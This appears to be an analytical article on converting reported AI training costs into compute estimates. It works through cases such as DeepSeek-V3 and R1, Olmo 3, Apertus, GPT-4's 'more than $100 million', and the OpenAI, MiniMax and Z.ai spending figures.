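If the final run was 10–23% of DeepSeek's development spending, as at the three companies with recent data, its development computing cost roughly $24–56 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries. DeepSeek's actual share is unknown, so this range only illustrates how much counting development could raise the reported cost. The 5,000 hours for post-training presumably omit some costs too, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier model in its R1 series.

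*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cites DeepSeek's figure as an example of how developers usually report cost, as a single total equal to GPU-hours multiplied by a market rate. It points out that counting only pre-training hours misses a significant amount of later work.

### DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1

Some reported costs cover too little of a model's training to estimate its total compute. DeepSeek reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that its reasoning model, R1, cost $294,000 to train, but that figure covers only the further training of an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3.

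At $2 an hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, which gives a naive estimate of 1.8e23 FLOP for R1. That is about one-eighteenth of the compute used to train V3, even though R1 was built on V3. The corrected estimate adds the compute for both. At 1–20% utilization, the range for reinforcement learning, R1's additional training took between 5e21 and 1e23 FLOP. This brings R1's total to between 3.3e24 and 3.4e24 FLOP, almost all of it from V3. The combined cost is about $5.9 million.

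The wide uncertainty about utilization barely affects this total, since even the top of the range adds only 3%. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, also provides a little evidence that the range is reasonable. It gives about 3.6e20 FLOP for 4,000 A100-hours of post-training, or 8% of the chip's peak, although the figure covers fine-tuning as well as other stages. At 8% utilization, R1's added training would come to about 4e22 FLOP, or 1% of V3's.

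MiniMax reported a similar partial cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own models, lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning stage, which took three weeks on 512 H800s. That is about 258,000 chip-hours, which would give 3.2e23 FLOP at 35% utilization.

Before that stage, MiniMax had continued pre-training an earlier model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active parameters, this took about 2.1e24 FLOP, more than six times the naive estimate, not counting the earlier model's own training. For any model built from an existing one, the first thing to look for is the base model's cost or compute.

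### Olmo 3 and Apertus

The cost figure for Olmo 3, a more recent open model, covers the whole time that the Allen Institute for AI occupied a cluster. The institute set aside 1,024 H100s, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. At $2 per H100-hour, this comes to $2.75 million.

The naive estimate is 1.7e24 FLOP, which is 1.6 times the count of 1.06e24 for pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives 6.1 trillion tokens for the closely related Olmo 3.1, which would raise the count to 1.17e24, still well below the estimate. An outsider who knew only the $2.75 million cost and divided it by the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 would have got 2.0e24.

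The excess comes from chip-hours outside pre-training. Pre-training ran on 512 chips for the first nine and a half days and on all 1,024 for another 35. It used about 977,000 chip-hours, or 71% of the 1.38 million that the $2.75 million pays for. The rest covers the half of the cluster that pre-training didn't use at first, the later training stages, evaluations, and delays from an unstable cluster. The later stages added little compute for the time they took. For example, two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each added less than 4% to the compute count.

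Applying 35% utilization to the pre-training hours alone gives an estimate of 1.2e24, which is 15% too high. Olmo 3's utilization was 30% over those hours and 22% over all the hours in the bill.

Apertus, an open model hosted by a Swiss supercomputing center, has no published cost suitable for testing the full conversion, but it has good data for the last step, from GPU-hours to FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74e24 FLOP, 7% more than the product of 6, the parameter count and the token count. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures, downtime and a slow start. The developers estimate that repeating it on 4,096 chips would take about 90 days with overheads, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

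Apertus ran on a chip of the same generation as the H100, with about the same peak performance. Utilization was therefore about 32% over the 6 million hours and 21% over the 8.8 million, nearly the same as for Olmo 3.

The difference could matter legally. Someone who received a bill for 8.8 million chip-hours and assumed 35% utilization would estimate 1.1e25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 1e25. The developers' estimate is a third below that threshold.

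### Size and direction of the errors

| Model | Reported cost | Naive estimate | Corrected estimate | Count | Naive error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | $3 million | 6.9e23 | 2.6e23–6.3e23 | 3.9e23 | 1.8 times too high |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | 1.04 million chip-hours | 0.79 million chip-hours | Price test only | 1.3 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.576 million | 3.5e24 | 3.3e24 | 3.3e24 | 6% too high |
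| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.294 million | 1.8e23 | 3.3e24–3.4e24 | 3.3e24 for the base model | 18 times too low |
| MiniMax-M1 | $0.53 million | 3.2e23 | At least 2.1e24 | At least 2.1e24 | At least 6 times too low |
| Olmo 3 | $2.75 million | 1.7e24 | 1.2e24 | 1.06e24 | 1.6 times too high |

The largest errors came from the scope of the reported cost. Converting the cost of a whole project overestimates the final run's compute, while converting the cost of one late stage leaves out nearly all of it. The second error is easier to catch, because a few hundred thousand dollars is implausibly low for a leading model, whereas a project total of $3 million is a plausible cost for a single run.

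Price errors depended on who owned the hardware. OPT's logged rate was above both the rental price and the ownership cost that Cottier and colleagues had estimated, so converting at either would have given too many chip-hours. Even the closer estimate would have been 30% too high. BLOOM's implied rate fell between the two, so the rental price gave too few chip-hours and the ownership cost too many. The range between them therefore contained the correct figure.

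Utilization errors were smaller and all in the same direction. Over the hours a customer would pay for, utilization was 33% for DeepSeek-V3, 32% for BLOOM, 22% for Olmo 3 and 21% for Apertus. The usual 30–50% range describes clusters that are running smoothly, so 20–35% looks like a better assumption when the bill covers the whole period of a pre-training run. Four open models are a small sample, and a company with more experience of large clusters may lose less time.

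These tests are weakest on price. DeepSeek and the developers of Olmo 3 and EngGPT2 all multiplied their own chip-hours by an assumed rate of 2 dollars or euros per chip-hour, so their costs can't be used to test whether an outsider would have found the right price. Only OPT and BLOOM offer any check, and BLOOM's cost figure is the estimated value of a grant. Both models were trained on A100s, so neither tests an estimate that uses Blackwell prices, which are far more volatile.

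## What "more than $100 million" says about GPT-4

The open models in the previous section came with token counts or chip-hours, but OpenAI published neither for GPT-4. OpenAI's best-known statement about the cost is a short answer Sam Altman gave at a public event in April 2023.

### The exchange at MIT

Altman was speaking at an MIT event that The Decoder identifies as Imagination in Action. Most of the coverage was about his comments on model size. He thought people paid too much attention to parameter counts and expected future progress to come from something other than ever larger models.

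GPT-4 was rumored at the time to have cost $100 million to train. Kundu reports in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Altman, when asked about this, said the model had cost more than that but did not elaborate.

The $100 million figure came from the rumor and the question, and Altman added only that the true cost was higher. He didn't say how much higher, or whether he meant the final training run, all the computing that went into the model, or the whole project including salaries. The remark is otherwise a good source, because Altman ran the company and had presumably seen the bills, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 eight months earlier.

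Within days, a newsletter dated April 18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023), dropped the lower bound and said that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million". Anyone converting that figure into compute would treat a minimum as the actual cost. Analytics Vidhya's *The End of the Giant AI Models Era* (2023) kept the minimum but applied it to ChatGPT, making it appear that Altman volunteered that training ChatGPT took over $100 million. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, an earlier model, so a reader could easily assign the whole sum to that model.

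A year later Meyer was more careful and wrote that Altman had "vaguely pegged" the cost at "more than" $100 million. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index also reported the figure as a lower bound. But "Altman said it cost over $100 million" still sounds as if he picked the number. A chief executive's own number would probably be close to the real cost, but one picked by someone in the audience might not be.

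Two other figures from the same week are easy to mistake for GPT-4's. VentureBeat wrote that ChatGPT had reportedly needed more than 10,000 GPUs to train. It also quoted the technology chief of Run AI, a company that helps customers share GPUs, who said a state-of-the-art language model can require hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Someone who assumed GPT-4 was trained on 10,000 A100s for 95 days at 34% utilization would get 8.7e24 FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

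### Testimony in the Musk trial

OpenAI's costs came up again in court in 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. After a three-week trial, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), so it never ruled on the merits.

The cost figures in the testimony cover the whole company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said computing costs grew from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026. The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) adds a target of about $600 billion in total through 2030, which came from a Reuters source rather than Brockman.

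None of these figures is specific to GPT-4, and the totals include the cost of serving customers. Interpolating between Brockman's figures of $30 million for 2017 and $50 billion for 2026 doesn't help either, because a constant growth rate would put 2022 at about $1.8 billion, more than four times the $400 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute and data that year. Altman's 2023 answer therefore appears to be OpenAI's only figure for GPT-4 itself.

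### Three prices for the same chip-hours

Outsiders published several estimates in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI has released no figures that would confirm or correct them.

In 2023 SemiAnalysis published a detailed account of GPT-4's architecture and training. It described a model with more than a trillion parameters, only some of which are active for each token, and said OpenAI was running it on A100s. According to summaries that circulated online, training used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization, for a total of about 2.15e25 FLOP. The summaries attribute part of the low utilization to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

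The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* puts GPT-4's training cost at about $63 million. This figure was calculated from compute at an assumed cloud price of about $1 per A100-hour, rather than taken from a leaked bill.

Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours. At $1 an hour, that costs $54–60 million, slightly less than $63 million, so some of the inputs are probably rounded.

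Two later estimates of the final run's cost used other prices. The 2024 AI Index estimated $78 million from cloud rental prices, and Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million from the amortized cost of owned hardware. Dividing each total by 57 million chip-hours gives the implied price per chip-hour.

| Estimate of the final run | Total | Implied price per A100-hour | Kind of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
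| SemiAnalysis, 2023 | $63 million | $1.11 | Assumed cloud price of about $1 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | $78 million | $1.37 | Historical cloud rental |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | $40 million | $0.70 | Owner's amortized cost, with electricity |

The $0.70 matches the hourly cost of owning an A100, as calculated earlier for a run starting in May 2022. A run of 90 to 100 days that ended in August would have started in May.

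The $1.37 per chip-hour is harder to check because it is the cost divided by an assumed number of chip-hours. It is about 20% below the $1.71 implied for BLOOM, which is plausible if the two estimates used prices from different cloud providers.

The three totals are therefore costs for roughly the same 57 million chip-hours. This agreement is weaker support for that number than it looks, because all three estimates probably go back to one set of leaks. Epoch AI supplied the data for both the AI Index estimate and the $40 million, and it relied on second-hand reports of GPT-4's hardware and training time. Its database lists the same training time as the SemiAnalysis account, 90 to 100 days.

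The other two figures from Cottier and colleagues follow from the same run. Multiplying $40 million by their development multiplier of 2.2 gives $88 million, close to the $90 million they report for hardware over GPT-4's whole development. At about $30,600 per installed A100, 25,000 chips would cost $765 million, close to their figure of $800 million for buying the cluster.

Swapping one of these figures for another changes forecasts as well as compute estimates. Cottier and colleagues predicted a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027, based on $40 million in March 2023 and a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Starting from Altman's $100 million instead would move that date about a year earlier, even if the two figures differed only because they cover different costs.

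The dataset size offers another way to check the leaks, although the figure comes from the same account. The Decoder's summary gives 13 trillion training tokens. For the short formula to produce 2.15e25 FLOP from that many tokens, the model would need about 276 billion active parameters:

2.15e25 ÷ (6 × 13e12) ≈ 2.8e11

Reports of GPT-4's total size range from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, so between 15% and 28% of them would be active, which is reasonable for a mixture-of-experts model. Using the full trillion instead of only the active parameters would give 7.8e25 FLOP, 3.6 times as much. The leaked numbers are consistent with one another, but that doesn't show they are true.

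### Converting $100 million

Altman's figure is useful because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, it was not derived from a compute estimate. The rumor behind the question he was asked may have been, but his "more" presumably came from what he knew. Converting his figure to compute is therefore not circular, whereas converting the $40 million, $63 million or $78 million figures would only return the compute estimate they came from, about 2.2e25 FLOP.

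The conversion uses 34% utilization, the middle of the leaked range. The A100's peak is 3.12e14 FLOP per second, so one chip-hour gives

3,600 × 3.12e14 × 0.34 ≈ 3.8e17 FLOP

If the $100 million paid only for the final run, the three prices give:

- At $0.70 per hour, $100 million buys 143 million chip-hours, or 5.5e25 FLOP.
- At $1.00, it buys 100 million chip-hours, or 3.8e25 FLOP.
- At $1.37, it buys 73 million chip-hours, or 2.8e25 FLOP.

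If the sum also paid for experiments, the final run cost the total divided by 2.2. At $0.70 per chip-hour, that is 65 million chip-hours, or 2.5e25 FLOP. If the sum paid for research staff as well, the final run's computing was about 28% of the total, which is 40 million chip-hours, or 1.5e25 FLOP.

The last column of the table reverses the calculation. It shows how much OpenAI would have spent under each reading if the final run took 57 million chip-hours.

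| What the $100 million covered | Price per A100-hour | Chip-hours in the final run | Training compute | Cost if the run took 57 million chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final run | $0.70 | 143 million | 5.5e25 | $40 million |
| Final run | $1.00 | 100 million | 3.8e25 | $57 million |
| Final run | $1.37 | 73 million | 2.8e25 | $78 million |
| Final run and experiments | $0.70 | 65 million | 2.5e25 | $88 million |
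| Final run and experiments | $1.00 | 45 million | 1.7e25 | $125 million |
| Final run and experiments | $1.37 | 33 million | 1.3e25 | $172 million |
| Whole project with staff | $0.70 | 40 million | 1.5e25 | $143 million |

The whole-project reading appears only at the ownership price because Cottier and colleagues calculated staff shares for owned hardware. Salaries don't rise when computing costs more per hour, so the staff share would be smaller at rental prices.

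The table doesn't include the cost of buying the cluster. For $100 million, OpenAI could have bought about 3,300 installed A100s, which would have produced only 2.8e24 FLOP in 95 days. A cluster that small is hard to reconcile with the reports about GPT-4's hardware. Altman's answer would be literally true if the cluster cost $800 million, but few people would describe that as the cost of training one model.

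Utilization affects this estimate less than scope or price does. The 34% utilization figure appears to include time lost to failures, so it can be applied to the cost of the whole run. It is also close to the 32% for BLOOM and 33% for DeepSeek-V3. If OpenAI lost as much time as the Apertus developers, whose utilization over all billed hours was 21%, every compute figure in the table would fall by 38%.

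Using a price from the wrong year would cause a larger error. According to summaries of the SemiAnalysis account, the same pre-training in 2023 would have taken about 8,192 H100s for 55 days and cost $21.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is 1e18 FLOP per dollar, about three times the rate for the original run. At that rate, Altman's $100 million would buy 1e26 FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Part of the difference comes from the newer chip and part from an assumed utilization of about 56%, far above what OpenAI reportedly achieved.

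### What "more than" does to each number

Because Altman gave only a lower bound on cost, each compute figure in the table is a minimum under that row's interpretation of his statement. The final run used more than 3.8e25 FLOP if he meant that run alone and OpenAI's hourly cost was $1.00, or more than 1.5e25 FLOP if he meant the whole project on owned hardware. If the true total was $150 million, every compute figure would be 50% higher.

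If we don't know which costs the "more than $100 million" covers, the minimum is much lower. Suppose OpenAI paid $2.52 per A100-hour, the rate in Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, and spent only 13% of the money on the final run, the low end of the range for the final run's share of a whole project's cost. Then $100 million bought about 5 million chip-hours for the run, or 2e24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate. This minimum rules out a GPT-4 trained with a GPT-3-sized budget of 3e23 FLOP, but few people would have thought GPT-4 used so little compute.

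Every estimate in the table is above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. But if 13% of the money went to the final run instead of 28%, the whole-project estimate would fall to 7.1e24 FLOP, and the remark would no longer be enough to tell whether GPT-4 passed the threshold.

Altman set no upper limit. "More than that" would have been accurate even if the true cost had been five times the rumor, and OpenAI was keeping almost everything else about the model secret, so he might have given the same answer.

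### How the readings compare with Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2e25 FLOP and labels the estimate "Speculative". That label means the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 either way, from about 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP. Taken literally, the interval includes every figure in the table, so the label alone can't rule out any reading.

Even so, Epoch AI uses the estimate as a yardstick. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. If GPT-4 took 4e25 FLOP, the monthly number would drop to about 12.

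Epoch AI also estimates, from benchmark scores, that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6e25 FLOP to train. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes this figure and describes the model as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. Benchmark scores don't depend on leaked hardware details, so this is some evidence that GPT-4's training compute was near 2e25 FLOP. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI marks the figure as low-precision and the comparison between the two models also has to be right.

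If the leaked 57 million chip-hours are about right, the final run alone cost less than $100 million at any of the three prices, which contradicts Altman's statement. To cost $100 million at $0.70 per chip-hour, the 25,000 chips would have had to run for 238 days instead of 90 to 100. At $1.37, they would have needed 122 days. That gap is much smaller, and the leaked numbers are rough enough that they could account for it.

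The broader readings fit Altman's statement better. Compute for the final run and experiments comes to $125–172 million at the two cloud prices and $88 million on owned hardware, which is close to $100 million given how uncertain the 2.2 multiplier is. The whole project comes to about $143 million on owned hardware. Cottier and colleagues also concluded that developing a leading model already cost more than $100 million in total. So the most likely explanation is that Altman meant more than the final run. Converting the development-compute reading at the three prices gives 1.3e25 to 2.5e25 FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

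The final run alone fits equally well at a higher price per chip-hour, so that fit doesn't show that Altman meant development compute. At $1.75 per A100-hour, the final run's 57 million chip-hours would cost $100 million. BLOOM's implied rental price was $1.71, and OPT's logged rate of $2.52 would put GPT-4's final run at $144 million, almost exactly the $143 million for a whole project on owned hardware. Converting $100 million gives 1.5e25 FLOP under either reading, so the dollar figure and the compute alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

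The cost estimates that the readings have to match are also uncertain. For the amortized cost of GPU-trained models, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The final run alone, on owned hardware, could therefore have cost more than Altman's minimum of $100 million.

Newer evidence that final runs take 10–23% of development spending makes "more than $100 million" an even weaker constraint on GPT-4's training compute. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates a total of $500 million, which also fits that description. A $78 million final run would be 16% of that total, within the newer range. Dollar totals that differ by a factor of four or five are therefore all compatible with about 2e25 FLOP.

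### The terms with Microsoft

An estimator could settle the price, but not the scope, from OpenAI's 2022 agreement with Microsoft. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, explained why his company had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. He testified that Microsoft had helped it with "very capital-intensive projects like building giant data centers", according to WTOP News. Because Microsoft was both OpenAI's investor and its supplier, it had reasons to charge OpenAI a different price from other customers.

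Microsoft could have charged OpenAI less than the listed rental prices to make its investment go further, or close to a normal commercial rate, recovering part of the investment as cloud revenue. Cottier and colleagues warn that public cloud prices are less reliable for a single model when the developer has a special partnership with its cloud provider, and GPT-4 is a clear example.

The terms also determine which hours OpenAI paid for. If it had the 25,000 chips to itself for six months at $1 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $110 million, already more than $100 million before salaries. A 95-day run would use only 57 million of the 110 million chip-hours. Converting the whole bill at 34% utilization would give 4.2e25 FLOP, nearly twice what the run used, because the remaining chip-hours would have gone to experiments, other models or idle time.

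## Estimating one model's compute from company accounts

Company accounts, like OpenAI's bill from Microsoft in 2022, cover far more than one training run. A prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public, or a leaked investor document may give one total for a year's computing. Researchers can still estimate one model's compute from such a total, but they have to build up that model's share s in several steps.

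### From a yearly total to one model

1. Start from the compute line. Total expenses also include salaries and marketing.
2. Subtract the cost of serving customers, including people who use the product for free. The rest is development compute, which pays for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final training runs.
3. If the company spread some of the cost over several years, work out what it actually spent in the period.
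4. List the models that the money paid for. Companies release a model some time after paying for it, and the studies below assume a lag of one quarter.
5. Multiply development compute by the share that goes to final runs.
6. Divide the result among the models on the list.
7. Convert each model's part into FLOP with the price, chip and utilization for the period.

In symbols, steps 2, 5 and 6 give

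s = d × q × w

where d is development's share of the compute bill, q is the final runs' share of development compute, and w is one model's share of the spending on final runs. Accounts sometimes contain enough to work out d. Outsiders have to estimate q and w from what they know about the models, and so far they have published estimates of q for only three companies: OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

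### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share from press reports about documents the company gave investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI's compute costs for the year were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, amortized over "multiple years".

Amortization spreads the cost of research over several years, as depreciation does for servers. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so it treated the $1 billion annual charge as half of $2 billion in actual spending. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for development. Epoch AI combined the two categories because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research.

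A different schedule would change the result only modestly. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of $5 billion in development spending, or about $480 million. With a three-year schedule, research spending would be $3 billion, total development spending would be $6 billion, and the share would drop to 8%. The share could also be higher, because the charge for 2024 may include research from the year before. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on research in 2023 and half of that were included in the $1 billion charge, its 2024 research spending would be only $1.5 billion, and the share would rise to 10.7%.

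The documents were also partly a forecast, because OpenAI prepared them before the fourth quarter began. Epoch AI warned that they were not completely reliable but found the totals plausible. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and was losing a lot of money, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would imply a believable margin of about 50%.

In June 2026, Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* provided better evidence by publishing figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times had independently verified. In 2024, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development, and its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. Under US accounting rules, companies normally record research costs in the year they do the research, so the amortization problem should not affect the $7.81 billion.

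Epoch AI's $5 billion fits within that line item and leaves $2.8 billion for salaries and other research costs. The published figures don't separate compute from staff, so they set only an upper limit on compute spending. If all $7.81 billion had paid for compute, the final runs would account for about 6% of it. The cost of revenue was $850 million above the inference forecast, perhaps because it includes other costs of serving customers or because the fourth quarter cost more than OpenAI had expected.

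### The estimate for GPT-4.5

Most of the $480 million went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated this cost from the hardware because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of FLOP. It based the cluster size on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on an outside estimate. It thought the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

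| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Length of the run in days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The midpoints give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end, but neither case is likely.

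For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI instead derived costs from estimated ranges of FLOP. The ranges were 1e25 to 5e25 for GPT-4o, 1e24 to 1e25 for GPT-4o mini, and 1e24 to 1e26 for the video model Sora Turbo. Epoch AI assumed that the o-series reasoning models added 1–30% to the compute of their base models. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges and 5.9e17 FLOP per dollar (an H100 at $2.12 an hour and 35% utilization), GPT-4o cost about $38 million, Sora Turbo $17 million, and the rest about $12 million together. The total with GPT-4.5 is about $460 million, close to the $480 million implied by the 9.6% share.

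OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute, with the research cost restated, and 74% of that went to development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of development spending, and GPT-4.5 accounted for about 81% of the spending on final runs. Multiplying these three shares gives s = 0.058 for GPT-4.5, so the most expensive model of the period accounted for about 6% of the company's compute spending.

Step 6 can produce large errors if the estimator has no evidence about individual models. Epoch AI names four significant releases from the period (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the o3 preview and Sora Turbo). An equal split would assign each one $120 million, which is less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4.5 and three times the estimate for GPT-4o. It's safer to assume that most of the money went to one model, unless there is evidence of several runs of similar size.

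The chip-hours behind the $390 million are available, so there is no need to convert the cost back into FLOP. At 20–35% utilization, 185 million H100-hours give 1.3e26 to 2.3e26 FLOP. If all the hardware inputs are also set to their low or high ends, the range widens to 6e25 to 4.9e26 FLOP.

### Why $3 billion is not 75 runs of GPT-4

OpenAI's $3 billion for training is 75 times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's final run, but OpenAI trained far fewer than 75 such models in 2024.

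Part of the problem is that the two sums use different prices. The $40 million is an amortized cost for someone who owns the chips, but OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024, and the $3 billion is what it paid cloud providers. Dividing the $3 billion by Stanford HAI's cloud-price estimate of $78 million cuts the ratio from 75 to 38.

The scopes also differ, because the $3 billion evidently covers much more than the final runs of released models. Epoch AI could attribute only about $480 million to those runs. The rest, together with the research budget, went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that OpenAI never released. If OpenAI counts large experiments as training, "training" in its documents is much closer to development compute than to the final run.

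However, 75 happens to be a reasonable estimate of the compute ratio. At 20–35% utilization on H100s at $2.12 an hour, $3 billion buys 1.0e27 to 1.8e27 FLOP, or 50 to 90 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By 2024, better chips had lowered the cloud price of GPT-4's compute enough to roughly offset the difference between owning and renting. Attributing the whole $3 billion to GPT-4.5 would overestimate its compute about eightfold.

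### The MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses

MiniMax and Z.ai listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses gave development compute directly, so steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the estimated cost of the final runs.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
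| Models released | April 2024 to March 2025 | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

They estimated the cost of the final runs by taking each model's FLOP count from Epoch AI's database and applying the conversion formula in reverse. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing a price and a utilization at random from log-normal distributions. If a developer had published too little to calculate a model's FLOP count, they drew that the same way. When a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's compute only once.

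The price per chip-hour directly affects the share because the cost of the final runs is an estimate at market prices, while development compute is the companies' reported spending. If MiniMax paid $1.50 per chip-hour instead of the median of $2.12, its final runs cost less and the share falls from 22.6% to 16%. At $3.00, the share rises to 32%.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They put this at about 40% of MiniMax's total, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million that the 22.6% share implies. They accepted such a high figure mainly because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and they think companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

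Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu point out that this is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the development total. If those experiments took 32.7% of development compute, matching Hailuo's share of revenue, the remaining models' share would be about 18%.

Z.ai's development total of $216 million is incomplete because it covers only fees to outside providers of computing. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, and its prospectus does not give the cost of using it for research. Adding that cost would raise the total and lower the share, to about 11% if the missing cost were a tenth of the reported one. MiniMax's total is more complete because the company rents all its research computing, a strategy its prospectus calls "light-asset", according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and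 MiniMax IPO*.

The exchange rate matters much less. Z.ai reports in renminbi, and Denain and Wu converted at 7.2 to the dollar, the 2025 average, although half of the spending period fell in 2024. A 2% error in the rate would move Z.ai's share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Using the shares for another company

Applying a company's own share to its own spending is circular. Denain and Wu calculated the share as

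q = C × p ÷ (3,600 × H × U × development compute)

where C is the FLOP of the final runs. Multiplying Z.ai's $216 million by 12.3% and converting the answer at the same values cancels p, H and U and gives Epoch AI's original FLOP estimates back.

Applying the share to a different company is not circular, and it removes some of the uncertainty. If both companies paid the same price and achieved the same utilization, p, H and U still cancel. The calculation then multiplies the company's development spending by the reference company's final-run FLOP per dollar of development spending. With Denain and Wu's middle values ($2.12 and about 23% utilization), this rate is roughly 3.7e16 FLOP per dollar for OpenAI, 4.7e16 for Z.ai and 8.7e16 for MiniMax. A company that spent $1 billion on development compute in 2024 or early 2025 would have used roughly 4e25 to 9e25 FLOP across all its final runs.

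The rate for a later year has to reflect that year's hardware and its price. Blackwell chips at November 2026 rental prices, for example, would roughly halve it.

As a rough test, each row of the next table predicts one company's spending on final runs from the other two companies' shares.

| Company | Estimated cost of final runs | Predicted from the other two shares | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
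| OpenAI | $480 million | $615 million to $1.13 billion | 1.3 to 2.4 times too high |
| MiniMax | $32 million | $14 million to $17 million | 1.8 to 2.4 times too low |
| Z.ai | $27 million | $21 million to $49 million | Between 1.3 times too low and 1.8 times too high |

An error of about a factor of two is good for such a crude method, but the test probably understates the error. The "estimated cost" in each row is an outsider's estimate, and all three use almost the same range of prices, so an error in the price wouldn't show up. Three companies are also too few to establish the spread, and nobody has checked a share against a developer's internal records.

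The shares may differ because a company behind the leaders can learn from their publications, train on their models' output, or know from their results that something is possible. It should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger part of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this account, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Z.ai fits poorly because its share is close to OpenAI's, even though its budget was less than a twentieth as large. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. For a leading American company, OpenAI's 9.6% is probably the best starting point, but the range should include MiniMax's 22.6%.

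All three figures are shares of spending. Because experiments usually run at lower utilization, the final runs' share of the FLOP is higher. If experiments ran at half the utilization, final runs that took 9.6% of the money performed 17.5% of the FLOP:

0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.904 × 0.5) ≈ 0.175

On the same assumption, the FLOP share would be 22% for Z.ai and 37% for MiniMax. Total compute would then be 5.7 times the final runs' compute for OpenAI, 4.6 times for Z.ai and 2.7 times for MiniMax. Only MiniMax's multiple falls within the earlier range of 1.2 to 4, which is also a ratio of FLOP. So lower utilization could explain part of the difference between the 2024 multiplier and the newer shares, but probably not all of it. The FLOP share applies only when the estimate starts from the total capacity of a company's chips.

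### Matching spending to releases

OpenAI's case shows that a single release date can greatly change the final runs' share. GPT-4.5 came out in the last quarter of the period that Epoch AI matched to 2024 spending. Without the one-quarter lag, only models released during 2024 would count, which would exclude GPT-4.5 and lower the share from 9.6% to about 2%. The share would also have fallen if OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a few months later.

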